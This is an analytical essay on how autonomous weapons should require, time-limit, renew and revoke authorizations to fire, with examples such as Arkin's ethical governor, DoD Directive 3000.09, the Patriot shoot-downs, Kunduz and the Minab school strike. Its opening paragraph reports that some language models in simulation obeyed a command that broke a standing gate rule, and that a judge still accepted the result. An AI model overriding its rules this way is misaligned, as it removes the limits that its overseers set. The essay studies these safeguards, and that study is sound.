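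This is weak evidence about authorizations to fire. The tests used only ten commands, were all run in simulation, and mostly involved watching gates and dealing with unknown vehicles. The models were also old and small by 2026 standards, so better ones may not fail in the same ways. In one case, a command to send every robot to the east gate conflicted with a rule that each gate must keep at least one. Some models obeyed the command anyway, and the judge could still accept the result if the overall aim seemed to have been met.

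Selecting only three rules would be especially risky for an armed robot. If the software fails to retrieve the rule that protects hospitals, the model may approve an attack beside one. Missing an authorization is less dangerous, because a robot under the licensing rule then holds fire. Designers who use this kind of search should therefore use it only for authorizations and check every prohibition every time. A still safer design would have the model draft the record for a person to approve and leave the decision at the moment of firing to ordinary logic.

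### Who issues the authority and who accepts it

Several people share responsibility for an authorization. Arkin and colleagues assign great responsibility to both the person who writes the rules of engagement and the person who translates them into a form the machine can use. A commander approves the mission, and an operator accepts the rules before sending the robot out. In the truck example, Major Ruiz may have meant only trucks carrying bridges, but if Sergeant Lind leaves out "HasBridge", the robot may attack an empty truck.

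Another safeguard is to require several officers to approve the same use of force. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes turning rules of engagement, targeting directives and mission plans into executable clauses that a legal officer reviews. For specified kinds of engagement, the system would permit force only if each designated officer's separate control returned "allow", so that one compromised component couldn't authorize force alone. The proposal leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, and its example mission plan is for a fictional search-and-rescue drone.

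Arkin's team built a program called the Responsibility Advisor for the operator's part in authorization. In the full design, the operator must inspect every obligating constraint for the mission, understand its justification and accept it with a checkbox. The explanations must show why military necessity exists, how the robot decides who is a target, and how it will keep its response proportionate. The program would also show the operator similar past missions and what expert ethicists thought of them.

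The 2009 prototype implemented part of this in five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, which a stand-in for the military network verifies.
2. The operator chooses a mission from a list that a commander has already approved.
3. The program displays the mission's obligations one at a time. The operator clicks "next" to accept each one, then sees related cases from the news.
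4. The program displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts those in the same way.
5. The operator types their name to take responsibility, and the program sends the constraints to the governor.

To test the program, an experimenter played an inexperienced user in two scenarios. The first reused the cemetery funeral, which came from a 2006 news report about American forces who declined to bomb Taliban fighters. The program displayed both the obligation to fire and the prohibition that overrode it. The second came from a video in which a helicopter crew shot three men planting a bomb and then received an order to kill the one who was wounded. For this scenario, the program displayed the user's duties towards prisoners and under the law of war.

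The test showed that the program could display the right text. It couldn't show whether operators understood the text, because the only user was an experimenter playing a part. The team was running further experiments to find out whether the program made users follow the rules more closely. Those results would be useful, but they wouldn't measure whether users understood the text.

Clicking "next" may not show that an operator understands an obligation. People routinely accept software licences without reading them, and an operator with twenty obligations to review before an urgent mission has a strong incentive to do the same. The operator also reads a description in ordinary language, while the robot follows the logical form. Someone could understand and accept "engage enemy bridge trucks" without learning that the condition also matches empty trucks.

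A better check would be to have the operator predict what the robot will do. The program could show the operator a bridge truck with no bridge, a driver running away on foot and a lone soldier beside the road, and ask whether the robot may fire at each. It could then run the same cases through the logical form and compare the answers. A disagreement would mean the operator had misunderstood the order or the translator had made a mistake, and either would be a reason to delay the mission. Matching answers wouldn't prove that the operator understood every case, but they would be much stronger evidence than a signature.

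People may also need to authorize an attack during the mission, when the robot meets something that no record covers. Arkin's team proposed that overriding a refusal to fire should require coded approval from two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, but that the operator could stop an attack alone. The team also suggested warning an operator who was about to fire when no obligation applied. These safeguards make sense for an override that would break the law of war, though the team thought it might be wiser to leave that option out. They are harder to defend for the armoured farm lorry, because the patrol in its path may not have time to wait for a second officer.

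## How does an authorization expire, and how does the robot learn of it?

Major Ruiz's order against the bridge truck is valid from 04:00 to 10:00, "unless withdrawn". By 07:00 the crew may have surrendered, friendly troops may have captured the truck, or the enemy may have called off the river crossing. The order would still be in the robot's memory, with three hours left before it expires.

### How permission to attack ends

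An authorization can end for reasons other than reaching its time limit or being revoked by a commander. The articles in this table are from Additional Protocol I, which the United States has not ratified, though it accepts some of the same rules as customary law.

| What happens | Source of the limit | Can the robot detect it without help? |
|---|---|---|
| The time runs out | The order | Yes, if its clock is right |
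| The target can no longer fight or move | The purpose of the order | Sometimes, but a disabled truck can look like a parked one |
| An enemy surrenders, or wounds leave him helpless | Article 41 | Sometimes |
| A civilian stops taking part in the fighting | Article 51(3) | Rarely |
| The target leaves the area | The order | Yes, if it has both positions right |
| The robot loses track of the target | The order, and the legal duty to verify targets | Yes |
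| The commander withdraws approval | The commander | Only if a message arrives |
| The mission's purpose lapses | The order and, for objects, article 52(2) | Rarely |

Article 41 protects anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds or sickness. He keeps this protection as long as he commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. Attackers must respect it if they recognize his condition or should recognize it in the circumstances. A robot's failure to notice a white flag therefore doesn't automatically excuse the people who sent it.

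Article 51(3) protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities. A villager who carries shells to a mortar in the morning is a lawful target while he is doing it, but not once he is back in his shop, though lawyers dispute exactly when his participation ends. A photograph of him with the shells might justify an attack that morning, but it doesn't show whether he is still a lawful target in the afternoon.

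Even after an attack is approved, Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The phrase "becomes apparent" is hard to apply to robots. A pilot may see children run out of a building, but if a robot cannot detect children and has no radio link, their presence will not become apparent to the robot or its operators.

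It would be odd if an army could escape the duty to cancel an attack by sending a machine that detects less. Article 57 also requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything feasible to verify targets. A sensible reading is that a commander who can't monitor an attack must set tighter limits on it beforehand, but the article doesn't state this explicitly.

An authorization should end permanently in some cases and be able to resume in others. If the truck leaves the river road and comes back, the robot can reasonably treat it as a target again, provided it never lost sight of it. Likewise, a wounded soldier loses his protection if he picks up his rifle and fires. But if Major Ruiz withdraws her approval, it should stay withdrawn until she issues a new one. And if the robot loses sight of the truck behind a barn, it shouldn't resume the attack on the first similar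 truck that comes out. Software needs some memory of past events to tell these cases apart.

### What Arkin's prototype keeps up to date

Arkin's ethical governor would detect some of these changes, because it recomputes its evidence each time the control software proposes an attack. But people write the mission's obligations before the robot sets out and give them no end time. An obligation such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged" would still allow the robot to fire on the third day of a mission, even if the two sides had signed a ceasefire on the second.

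Switching off an obligation's "active" flag during the mission would revoke the authorization, but a person has to do it. The published design gives no procedure for changing the flag when a mission's purpose lapses, and a robot that has lost its link can't receive the change.

The algorithm's loop condition could also stop an attack, because the loop runs only while military necessity exists. If headquarters could set "military necessity exists" to false, it could disarm the robot after a ceasefire. However, this would end every authorization at once, so headquarters couldn't use it to withdraw the authorization for one truck that has unloaded its bridge and keep those for three others that haven't. Like the flag, the condition depends on someone outside the robot to supply the new value.

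The robot has to check the damage before it fires again. If its target is now wounded or surrendering, it reclassifies him as a noncombatant. This protects him from a second shot, but it doesn't help someone who stopped being a lawful target before the first shot.

The algorithm handles disabled vehicles less well. Suppose the first missile stops a convoy truck and the driver is trapped inside, unhurt. The disabled truck is still an enemy convoy truck, so the obligation still matches it, and no prohibition covers disabled vehicles. Designers could fix this by adding "and the target can still move or fight" to the obligation, if the sensors can detect this.

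### Strikes on outdated information

Armies also act on outdated information without robots. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. A check against lists of protected buildings should have caught the planners' mistake about the location. It didn't, because the embassy had moved in 1996 and, as George Tenet, then the director of the CIA, told Congress, none of the databases used to validate targets had its new location.

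The outdated record in that case was a prohibition on firing. An authorization can safely expire with age, because the robot then holds fire. But a hospital must not lose its protection because nobody has renewed its entry. Protected places should stay on the list until someone removes them, and staff have to search for new ones to add.

In Gaza, the reported problem was the delay before an attack. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham, for an investigation +972 Magazine published in April 2024, that software alerted the army when a man it wanted to kill had entered his home. They said hours could pass before the bombing, sometimes without another check, and some strikes killed a man's family after he had left. The Israeli military denied using an artificial intelligence system to identify militants and said its procedures required an individual assessment of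 each target. But an assessment made when the man came home protects the others in the house only if somebody repeats it before the attack.

The most serious recent case is the American strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The site had once been part of a military compound. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the Iranians later walled it off and ran it openly as a school.

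Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry described a series of missed chances to correct the error. The government wanted an overwhelming first assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which left little time to review each one. Civilian-protection staff, whose numbers had been cut, never looked at the site. Some personnel expected Maven, Palantir's targeting system, to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

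The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that officials bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, and a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

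The account of the inquiry comes from unnamed officials and the Pentagon hasn't confirmed it, but it agrees with what Reuters' sources said in March about outdated targeting data. In October 2026, The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that senior officials intended to withhold the findings until after the elections at the earliest.

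The Minab strike shows that putting an end time on an approval is not enough, though it is no evidence of how an autonomous robot would behave, because people chose the target. The approval to strike was probably quite recent, but the information behind it was years old, and a commander could have renewed the approval every hour without making that information any newer. An authorization therefore needs a date for each piece of evidence it relies on, and should lapse when an essential piece gets too old. The record for the bridge truck does not meet this requirement, because it lists "drone photographs in the target folder" without a date.

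### Logics that track when a fact stops holding

To apply an end time, the robot's software has to reason about when facts start and stop being true. The propositional logic in Arkin's prototype has no notion of time. Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot published a logic that does, the event calculus, in 1986. It treats an authorization as a "fluent", a fact that can change, and works out from a list of events whether the fluent holds at a given time. A common simplified version uses two rules:

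HoldsAt(f, t₂) ← Happens(e, t₁) ∧ Initiates(e, f, t₁) ∧ t₁ < t₂ ∧ ¬Clipped(t₁, f, t₂)

Clipped(t₁, f, t₂) ← Happens(e, t) ∧ Terminates(e, f, t) ∧ t₁ < t < t₂

The arrow means "if". In words, a fact f holds at time t₂ if an earlier event started it and no event in between ended ("clipped") it.

Suppose the crew of the bridge truck unload the bridge at 06:20, and the robot meets the truck at 06:40. The software reasons as follows:

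1. Major Ruiz's order took effect at 04:00, which initiated the authorization.
2. The crew unloaded the bridge at 06:20, which terminated it.
3. The second event falls between 04:00 and 06:40, so the authorization is clipped.
4. The authorization doesn't hold at 06:40, and the robot must hold fire.

An end time works in the same way. The designers add an event called "10:00 arrives" and a rule that it terminates the authorization. They can also decide which endings are permanent. For example, they can write a rule that loading the bridge again initiates the authorization again. If they write no such rule for a withdrawal, only a new order can restore a withdrawn authorization.

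The weakness is in step 2. Software usually treats "not clipped" as true when it can't find a terminating event in its list. If the crew unloaded the bridge out of sight and nobody told the robot, the list contains only the order, so the software treats the authorization as still valid. This is the prohibition-only rule applied to time, because the robot may go on attacking until it learns of a reason to stop.

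Designers can reverse the default by requiring a recent confirmation:

HoldsAt(f, t₂) ← Happens(confirm f, t₁) ∧ 0 ≤ t₂ − t₁ ≤ d ∧ ¬Clipped(t₁, f, t₂)

An authorization expires d minutes after someone last confirmed it, or sooner if a known event ends it.

Deontic logics of deadlines address the related question of what happens to a duty when its time is up. Jan Broersen, Frank Dignum, Virginia Dignum and John-Jules Meyer developed one in 2004. In their logic, O(a ≤ d) is a duty to achieve a before d occurs. If d occurs and nobody has achieved a, the duty is violated at that moment. Arkin's undated obligations leave open when a robot that lets a truck go has breached its order. In the deadline logic, if the order is to destroy the truck before it reaches the river bank, the breach occurs when the truck gets there.

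A permission ends when its time runs out, whereas missing the deadline for a duty breaks a rule. If software used a single time for both, a robot with a duty to attack by 10:00 might accept a less certain identification as that time approached. If the duty persisted after its deadline, the robot might attack the truck after the tanks had crossed. It would be safer to record the duty's deadline separately from the time when the authority to fire ends. That authority should end on time even if the duty is unfulfilled.

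These logics tell the robot what follows from the events on its list. Somebody still has to get the events onto the list.

### Withdrawing an authorization by message

Revocation is the withdrawal of an authorization before its stated end. Suppose Major Ruiz learns at 07:10 that friendly troops have captured the bridge truck and are driving it home along the river road. A revocation could go as follows:

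1. She sends a message that names the authorization, A-31, and carries her digital signature.
2. The robot checks the signature and confirms that she has the power to withdraw the order.
3. It marks A-31 as withdrawn and stops any attack that relies on it, including one in progress if the weapon allows.
4. It sends back a signed acknowledgement.
5. If no acknowledgement arrives, her staff repeat the message and warn the troops in the truck that the robot may still attack them.

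The robot has to keep the reference number of every withdrawn authorization. Otherwise an enemy who had recorded the authorization could transmit it again after the withdrawal, and the robot would accept it because the signature is genuine. The list also lets the robot reject an authorization that arrives after the message withdrawing it.

A forged revocation is also a danger because it would stop the robot from firing. But when a robot is sent out to attack, wrongly holding fire usually does less harm than wrongly shooting. Designers could therefore let more people withdraw an authorization than issue one. For example, the soldiers driving the captured truck could carry a transmitter that signals nearby robots to hold fire.

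While the link works, revocation can end one authorization within seconds without affecting the others. Without a link it fails completely, and neither end can confirm what the other has received. If Major Ruiz receives no acknowledgement, the robot may have missed her message, or it may have stopped and its reply was lost. More acknowledgements don't solve this, because the last one can always be lost too, so she has to act as if the robot were still dangerous.

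Web browsers have had a similar problem. A website proves its identity with a digital certificate, which the issuer can revoke if a thief steals the site's key. When a browser can't reach the service that lists revoked certificates, it often accepts the certificate anyway, so an attacker who blocks the service can keep using the stolen key. Partly for this reason, browser makers and certificate issuers voted in 2025 to cut the maximum life of a certificate in stages from 398 days to 47.

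### Authorizations that lapse unless renewed

A lease is an authorization that lapses after a fixed time unless someone renews it. Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced leases to computing in 1989 for networks in which many machines keep copies of the same file. A machine could rely on its copy only until its lease ran out, so a broken connection couldn't leave it using an old copy indefinitely.

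Naval law set a time limit on some weapons as early as 1907. The eighth Hague Convention of that year forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. A drifting mine can't receive a message, so the treaty requires it to disarm itself.

With a one-hour lease, Major Ruiz's order would work like this:

1. At 04:00 she authorizes the attack until 05:00.
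2. Shortly before 05:00, her staff check that the tanks still need the bridge, that no friendly troops are on the road and that the photographs are recent enough.
3. If all is well, she signs a renewal until 06:00. If anything has changed, she doesn't.
4. If no renewal has reached the robot by 05:00, it stops treating A-31 as valid. It can still move, watch and report.

The robot must allow for errors in its clock. If the clock could be two minutes slow, the robot should stop at 04:58 by its own time. It should measure the hour from when she signed the order, not from when the message arrived, because otherwise a network delay would lengthen the lease. The lease also has to cover the weapon's flight. A missile that takes 30 seconds to arrive needs at least 30 seconds of authority left at launch, and a cruise missile can be in the air for more than an hour.

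Step 2 is the most likely to deteriorate in practice. An officer with forty leases to renew every hour may approve them all without looking, and a day of such renewals amounts to a single 24-hour approval. Software that renews the leases automatically would be worse.

### How long should an authorization last?

The distance a moving target could have travelled gives a rough guide to how long its authorization should last. Suppose the robot loses sight of a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h. After 20 minutes, the vehicle may be about 13 km away, so in open country it could be anywhere in a circle of about 560 square kilometres. After five minutes, the circle covers only about 35 square kilometres. If there is one similar vehicle for every 50 square kilometres, the larger circle contains about eleven others and the smaller one probably none or one. An authorization that depends on following a particular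 vehicle should therefore end within minutes of losing sight of it, unless the robot can identify it again by a unique feature.

Other changes have nothing to do with movement. Headquarters may cancel the operation, or friendly troops may take the road. Suppose events that void an approval arise on average once in 10 hours, at a constant rate, and the robot can't detect them. The chance that at least one has occurred after t hours is

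P(void by t) = 1 − e^(−t/10)

| Length of approval | Chance that it is void by its end | Average chance that it is void over its whole length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | 5% |
| 6 hours | 45% | 25% |
| 24 hours | 91% | 62% |

The last column matters if the robot is equally likely to meet its target at any moment. In that case, a shot fired under a 24-hour approval would more likely than not rely on an order that no longer had a basis.

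A commander can also choose the length of the lease based on the risk she will accept. If m is the average time between events that void the approval, and p is the highest acceptable chance that one occurs before the lease ends, the longest lease is −m × ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. For m = 10 hours and p = 5%, the longest lease is about 31 minutes.

These rates are invented, and real ones wouldn't be constant, because approvals go out of date faster during a retreat or just before a ceasefire. The formula counts only events that the robot can't detect, which gives commanders a reason to write precise orders. If the robot can check that the bridge is still on the truck, unloading the bridge no longer counts towards the rate, and the lease can safely be longer. An order to attack any truck on the road needs a shorter lease.

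### When communications fail

Suppose the enemy jams the robot's link at 07:05, five minutes after a renewal, and friendly troops capture the truck at 07:10. The robot loses its authority at a different time under each method:

| Situation | Revocation only, approval to 10:00 | One-hour lease only | Lease and revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link works, truck captured at 07:10 | Ends within seconds of the message | Ends at 08:00 | Ends within seconds of the message |
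| Link fails at 07:05, truck captured at 07:10 | **Ends at 10:00** | Ends at 08:00 | Ends at 08:00 |
| Link fails at 07:05, nothing else changes | Ends at 10:00, as intended | **Ends at 08:00, too early** | **Ends at 08:00, too early** |

Using both is better than using either alone when a truck changes hands. A lease limits how long the danger of a wrongful attack lasts, though the robot could still destroy the captured truck at 07:45.

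The last row shows why an army might refuse a short lease. An enemy who knows that the robots have one-hour leases can disarm all of them by jamming their links for an hour, then drive the bridge to the river. Armies want autonomous robots partly because jamming disables remotely controlled ones, and a short lease gives up some of that advantage.

Commanders can reduce this problem without giving up leases. Troops near the robot could renew its authority over a short-range link that is harder to jam. The order could also narrow in stages, so that after an hour without contact the robot may attack only trucks it can see carrying a bridge, and after three hours it may attack nothing. Machines that protect people need separate rules, because a missile defence that switched itself off when the radio failed would leave those people unprotected. The case for stopping is strong for a robot on the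 attack, because a headquarters that can't reach it can't tell it about the school either.

### The American directive

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), requires weapons to complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. A weapon that can't do this must terminate the engagement or get further input from its operator before continuing, so the default is to stop, as with a lease.

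The directive sets no maximum in hours or kilometres. If a commander intends a robot to hunt trucks across a province for a month, a month-long authorization is consistent with her intentions. The directive also concerns engagements and doesn't require anyone to renew an approval while the robot is searching for a target.

Three senior officials must verify the limits on time and area before most new autonomous weapons enter formal development. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review when there is an urgent military need. The directive also requires clear procedures for switching functions off, and it defines "operator-supervised" weapons as those that let operators stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. Operators can intervene only while their link to the weapon works.

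The directive has become less specific about lost communications. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected, and the 2012 version required those on unmanned platforms not to select and attack new targets by themselves if they lost contact. The 2023 version has no such sentence. It lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of "failure", and requires designers to reduce the probability and consequences of failures to acceptable levels. It adds that this doesn't mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

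CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. If the department met the early September deadline, the directive's wording on time, area and failures may have changed.

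### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty with 128 parties. In 2023 the treaty's group of governmental experts agreed on a report. It recommended that states, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. But the report isn't binding, and "when necessary" lets each state decide when to apply these limits.

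The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, didn't turn these recommendations into rules. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reported that seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on one. But the conference decides by consensus, so any state can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of binding commitments.

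The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Under such a treaty, no order could authorize the robot to shoot the lone soldier. The robot might still be allowed to attack the bridge truck, and the length of its authorization would then matter a good deal.

The same convention already sets time limits for mines. Under a protocol amended in 1996, at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must disable enough of the rest that no more than one in a thousand of the scattered mines still works after 120 days.

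## Does requiring an authorization prevent killings that prohibitions alone would allow?

If the order is narrow enough, requiring an authorization clearly helps prevent a robot from shooting a lawful target whom there is no military reason to attack, such as the lone soldier in the field. It is harder to say whether the requirement also helps prevent the robot from shooting a civilian when its software fails to detect that a prohibition applies, because the robot may check the authorization with the same camera that caused the mistake.

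### A weapon that checks only for protected people and objects

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, proposed what they call a "minimally just" design, which is simpler than Arkin's. People still choose the target and order the strike. The weapon's software then looks for protected symbols such as a red cross, protected sites, and signs of surrender. If it detects any of these that nobody expected, the weapon aborts the attack.

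Galliott and Scholz contrast this with a "maximally just" machine, which would reason about everything that is ethically acceptable. They regard Arkin's ethical governor as the most advanced prototype of one. Such a machine might take a justified shot that its engineers had not foreseen. But Galliott and Scholz argue that its complicated reasoning also creates more opportunities for fatal errors, especially when interests conflict.

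The software in a minimally just weapon checks only prohibitions. However, the weapon attacks only what a person has ordered it to attack, so the authorization comes from outside the weapon. The lone soldier is safe from it unless someone orders a strike on him. A robot that used the same software but searched for its own targets could shoot him, because it would check only prohibitions.

Galliott and Scholz limit the weapon's check to "unexpected" symbols and leave known ones to the people who plan the strike, because an enemy might paint a red cross on an ammunition store. If those planners wrongly decide that a marked hospital is a disguised ammunition store, the weapon will not prevent the attack.

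Most people who need protection wear no emblem, as *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out, so a weapon has to recognize them from their condition or behaviour. A wounded soldier lying in a ditch may look much like a healthy one waiting in ambush.

Galliott and Scholz discussed other researchers' experiments with altered stop signs but reported no test of their own. One team made image-recognition software misread every altered sign as a speed limit. Another team found that software that first locates the sign in a wider scene made no such errors. Software could also misread a red cross, because an enemy could alter a hospital's markings in ways that people wouldn't notice.

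*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) later demonstrated parts of the idea. An existing object detector found the red crosses on tents and trucks in images of a mobile military hospital. In other trials, software picked out a person with a white flag, a person with hands behind the head, and two people with raised hands standing apart from a rifle. These examples show that the software can recognize such things, but not how often it misses them.

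### A machine that estimates military advantage

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, gave the machine much more to decide. For each possible attack, their model predicts the likely results and scores them for military advantage and for the well-being of civilians. It then calculates an expected score:

Expected score = Σ (probability of a result × score of that result)

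The symbol Σ means "add these up for every likely result". Suppose the software scores the destruction of a convoy truck at 10, and a missile has an 80% chance of destroying the truck and otherwise achieves nothing. The expected military advantage is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If a shot has a 90% chance of killing the lone soldier and the software scores his death at 1, the expected advantage is 0.9.

The model then rejects attacks on unlawful targets, attacks that would break weapons treaties, and attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive. If two targets offer a similar advantage, it rejects the one whose attack would cause more harm. It also searches for the attack with the best balance between advantage and harm. If several attacks pass every test, it ranks them by military advantage. If none passes, the machine doesn't attack.

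One test comes close to requiring military necessity. The commander sets minimum scores, and the model rejects any attack that scores below them, even if it would harm no civilians. With a minimum of 5 for military advantage, the robot could attack the truck but not the lone soldier. With a minimum of 0.5, it could attack both.

The commander can also set minimums for narrower goals, such as gaining ground or disrupting the enemy, but this still differs from naming the targets. If the robot comes across an enemy radar van that no order mentions and scores it at 7, the van meets the minimum. The reason for killing the crew then comes from the robot's score and not from an order. Zurek and colleagues do allow commanders to keep some of these decisions. For example, a commander could choose the target herself and leave the robot to find the least harmful way of attacking it.

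They call their system hypothetical and didn't test it as a whole, though they refer to earlier experiments on some of the legal tests. They also assume the machine can already filter out unlawful targets, and they say the main difficulty is scoring the results. A program needs a number for each result, but reasonable commanders might disagree, for instance, about whether to attack an enemy headquarters meeting in a museum full of art or in a hotel full of civilians.

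| Design | Source of the reason to attack | May it attack the lone soldier? | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally just weapon | A person orders each strike | Only if someone orders it | Example images of emblems and surrender |
| Licensing rule in the ethical governor | A commander's mission rule | Only if a rule covers him | Two simulated missions that didn't isolate the requirement |
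| Model that scores military advantage | The machine's estimate and the commander's minimum | Only if he scores above the minimum | No trial of the whole system |

All three designs can spare the lone soldier, but a killing is easier to investigate under the licensing rule than under the scoring model. Investigators can read the commander's rule and see whether it covered the soldier. Under the scoring model, they would also have to reconstruct why the machine scored him as it did.

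### How many mistakes would a second check catch?

Suppose a robot encounters 800 protected people and objects during a campaign, and its recognition software fails to apply a prohibition to 2% of them. Under the prohibition-only rule, the robot may fire at 800 × 0.02 = 16 of them.

Suppose the robot also needs an authorization, and its order covers "enemy vehicles and armed enemy soldiers". The same software decides who fits that description. If it mistakes a farmer with a shovel for an armed enemy soldier, he loses his protection and also matches the order. If all 16 mistakes are like this, the authorization requirement prevents none of the resulting killings.

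A different order might require the robot to confirm the target with an independent source, such as a radio signal that only the convoy's vehicles transmit. Suppose this check wrongly matches 5% of protected people and objects, and its errors are independent of the camera's. The expected number exposed then falls from 16 to 16 × 0.05 = 0.8, though there is about a 56% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) that at least one of the 16 remains exposed.

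Independence is easy to overestimate. Dust may block the camera and weaken the radio signal at the same time, and two recognition programs may have learned from the same unrepresentative photographs. Let c be the share of the camera's mistakes in which a common cause makes the second check fail as well. If the second check errs 5% of the time in the other cases, then:

Expected number exposed = 16 × (c + (1 − c) × 0.05)

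| Share of mistakes with a common cause (c) | Expected number exposed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8 |
| 10% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 8.4 |
| 100% | 16 |

If the two checks fail from a common cause in only one case out of ten, the number exposed nearly triples. Engineers would therefore learn more from measuring how often the checks fail together than from measuring each error rate separately.

A narrow order can help even without a second sensor. Suppose the 16 wrongly cleared people and objects are spread evenly across a district, and the order covers a strip of road that makes up 5% of it. On average, 0.8 would be inside the strip. The robot's position usually comes from satellite navigation, so a bad camera image needn't affect it. But civilians use roads too, so a convoy route through a market town could contain most of the 16.

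These rates are invented, and a real robot wouldn't have one fixed rate for each check. As *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues, reliability is not a simple measure that engineers can derive straightforwardly. A system that errs 2% of the time on a clear morning may err far more often at dusk or in a crowded street.

If the second check recognizes only 80% of the real convoy trucks, it also blocks a fifth of the lawful shots that the robot would otherwise have taken.

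### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after the Patriot system misidentified each one as a missile. In March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. In April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot.

In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. As the aircraft descended, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules of engagement allowed the Patriot crew to shoot down such missiles in self-defence, and the crew had about a minute to decide. The board found that the computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and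 it thought they should have matched the threat from Iraq.

The crew therefore had an authorization, and according to their computer the target fitted it. A robot under the licensing rule would have fired too, because the same wrong classification both made the Tornado look like a threat and satisfied the authorization requirement.

As another check, military aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio signal to show that they are friendly. The board concluded that the Tornado's equipment had probably failed, and the battery hadn't loaded the codes for one of the signals. Even a working system of this kind serves only as a prohibition, because the lack of an answer doesn't show that the target is a missile. A stronger authorization would have required separate evidence of a missile, perhaps from another radar.

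The board also found that the crew's training had stressed reacting quickly and trusting the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Another safeguard might therefore be to require the target to keep matching the authorization for some time before the robot fires, though a battery under attack from a real missile may not have time to wait.

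A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot had engaged only nine ballistic missiles. When friendly aircraft so outnumber enemy missiles, even a tiny error rate can kill people. The two aircraft lost amount to roughly one per 20,000 sorties. Under those conditions, most of the objects tested against an authorization to shoot down missiles were friendly aircraft, however narrow the authorization looked on paper.

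Arkin had hoped that robots would avoid a human weakness called "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. His example was the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In the Tornado case, the false belief came from software that the crew had learned to trust.

### Mistakes that an authorization would not catch

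Devitt and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military forces harmed civilians. In some, commanders knowingly accepted the harm, but human error caused the vast majority. In those cases, attackers either missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for combatants.

An authorization requirement might have prevented few of these deaths. If attackers don't notice a family beside a lawful target, the authorization for the target is still valid. If they mistake a civilian for a combatant and their order covers combatants, the order will seem to cover him. The requirement helps only if the order doesn't cover the supposed combatant, or if it requires further evidence that the attackers don't have.

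Further evidence could have helped prevent the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity that ran the hospital, counted 42 deaths. Devitt and colleagues note that the hospital was on the no-strike list, yet the aircraft's crew attacked it because they mistakenly believed it was a military target.

According to the US military's 2016 investigation, the crew had orders to attack a different building. The coordinates they had entered pointed to an open field, so they looked for a nearby building that fitted the description and chose the hospital. A governor that required both the coordinates and the description to match would have blocked the attack. Crews sometimes look for the nearest match because coordinates can be wrong, and in those cases the governor would also block an attack on the right building.

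### Broad orders could make the requirement useless

A commander who dislikes the licensing rule can get around it by giving a broad order, such as one to engage every enemy in the valley, and no software can decide how narrow an order should be.

Supporters can reply that a broad order at least leaves a record of who gave it. An army could also refuse to load an order that states no purpose, or require a more senior officer to approve one that covers a whole class of people. These measures might discourage careless orders, but they wouldn't stop a senior officer who wanted a broad one. The benefit of the licensing rule therefore depends heavily on how an army writes its orders.

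### A soldier may choose to spare someone

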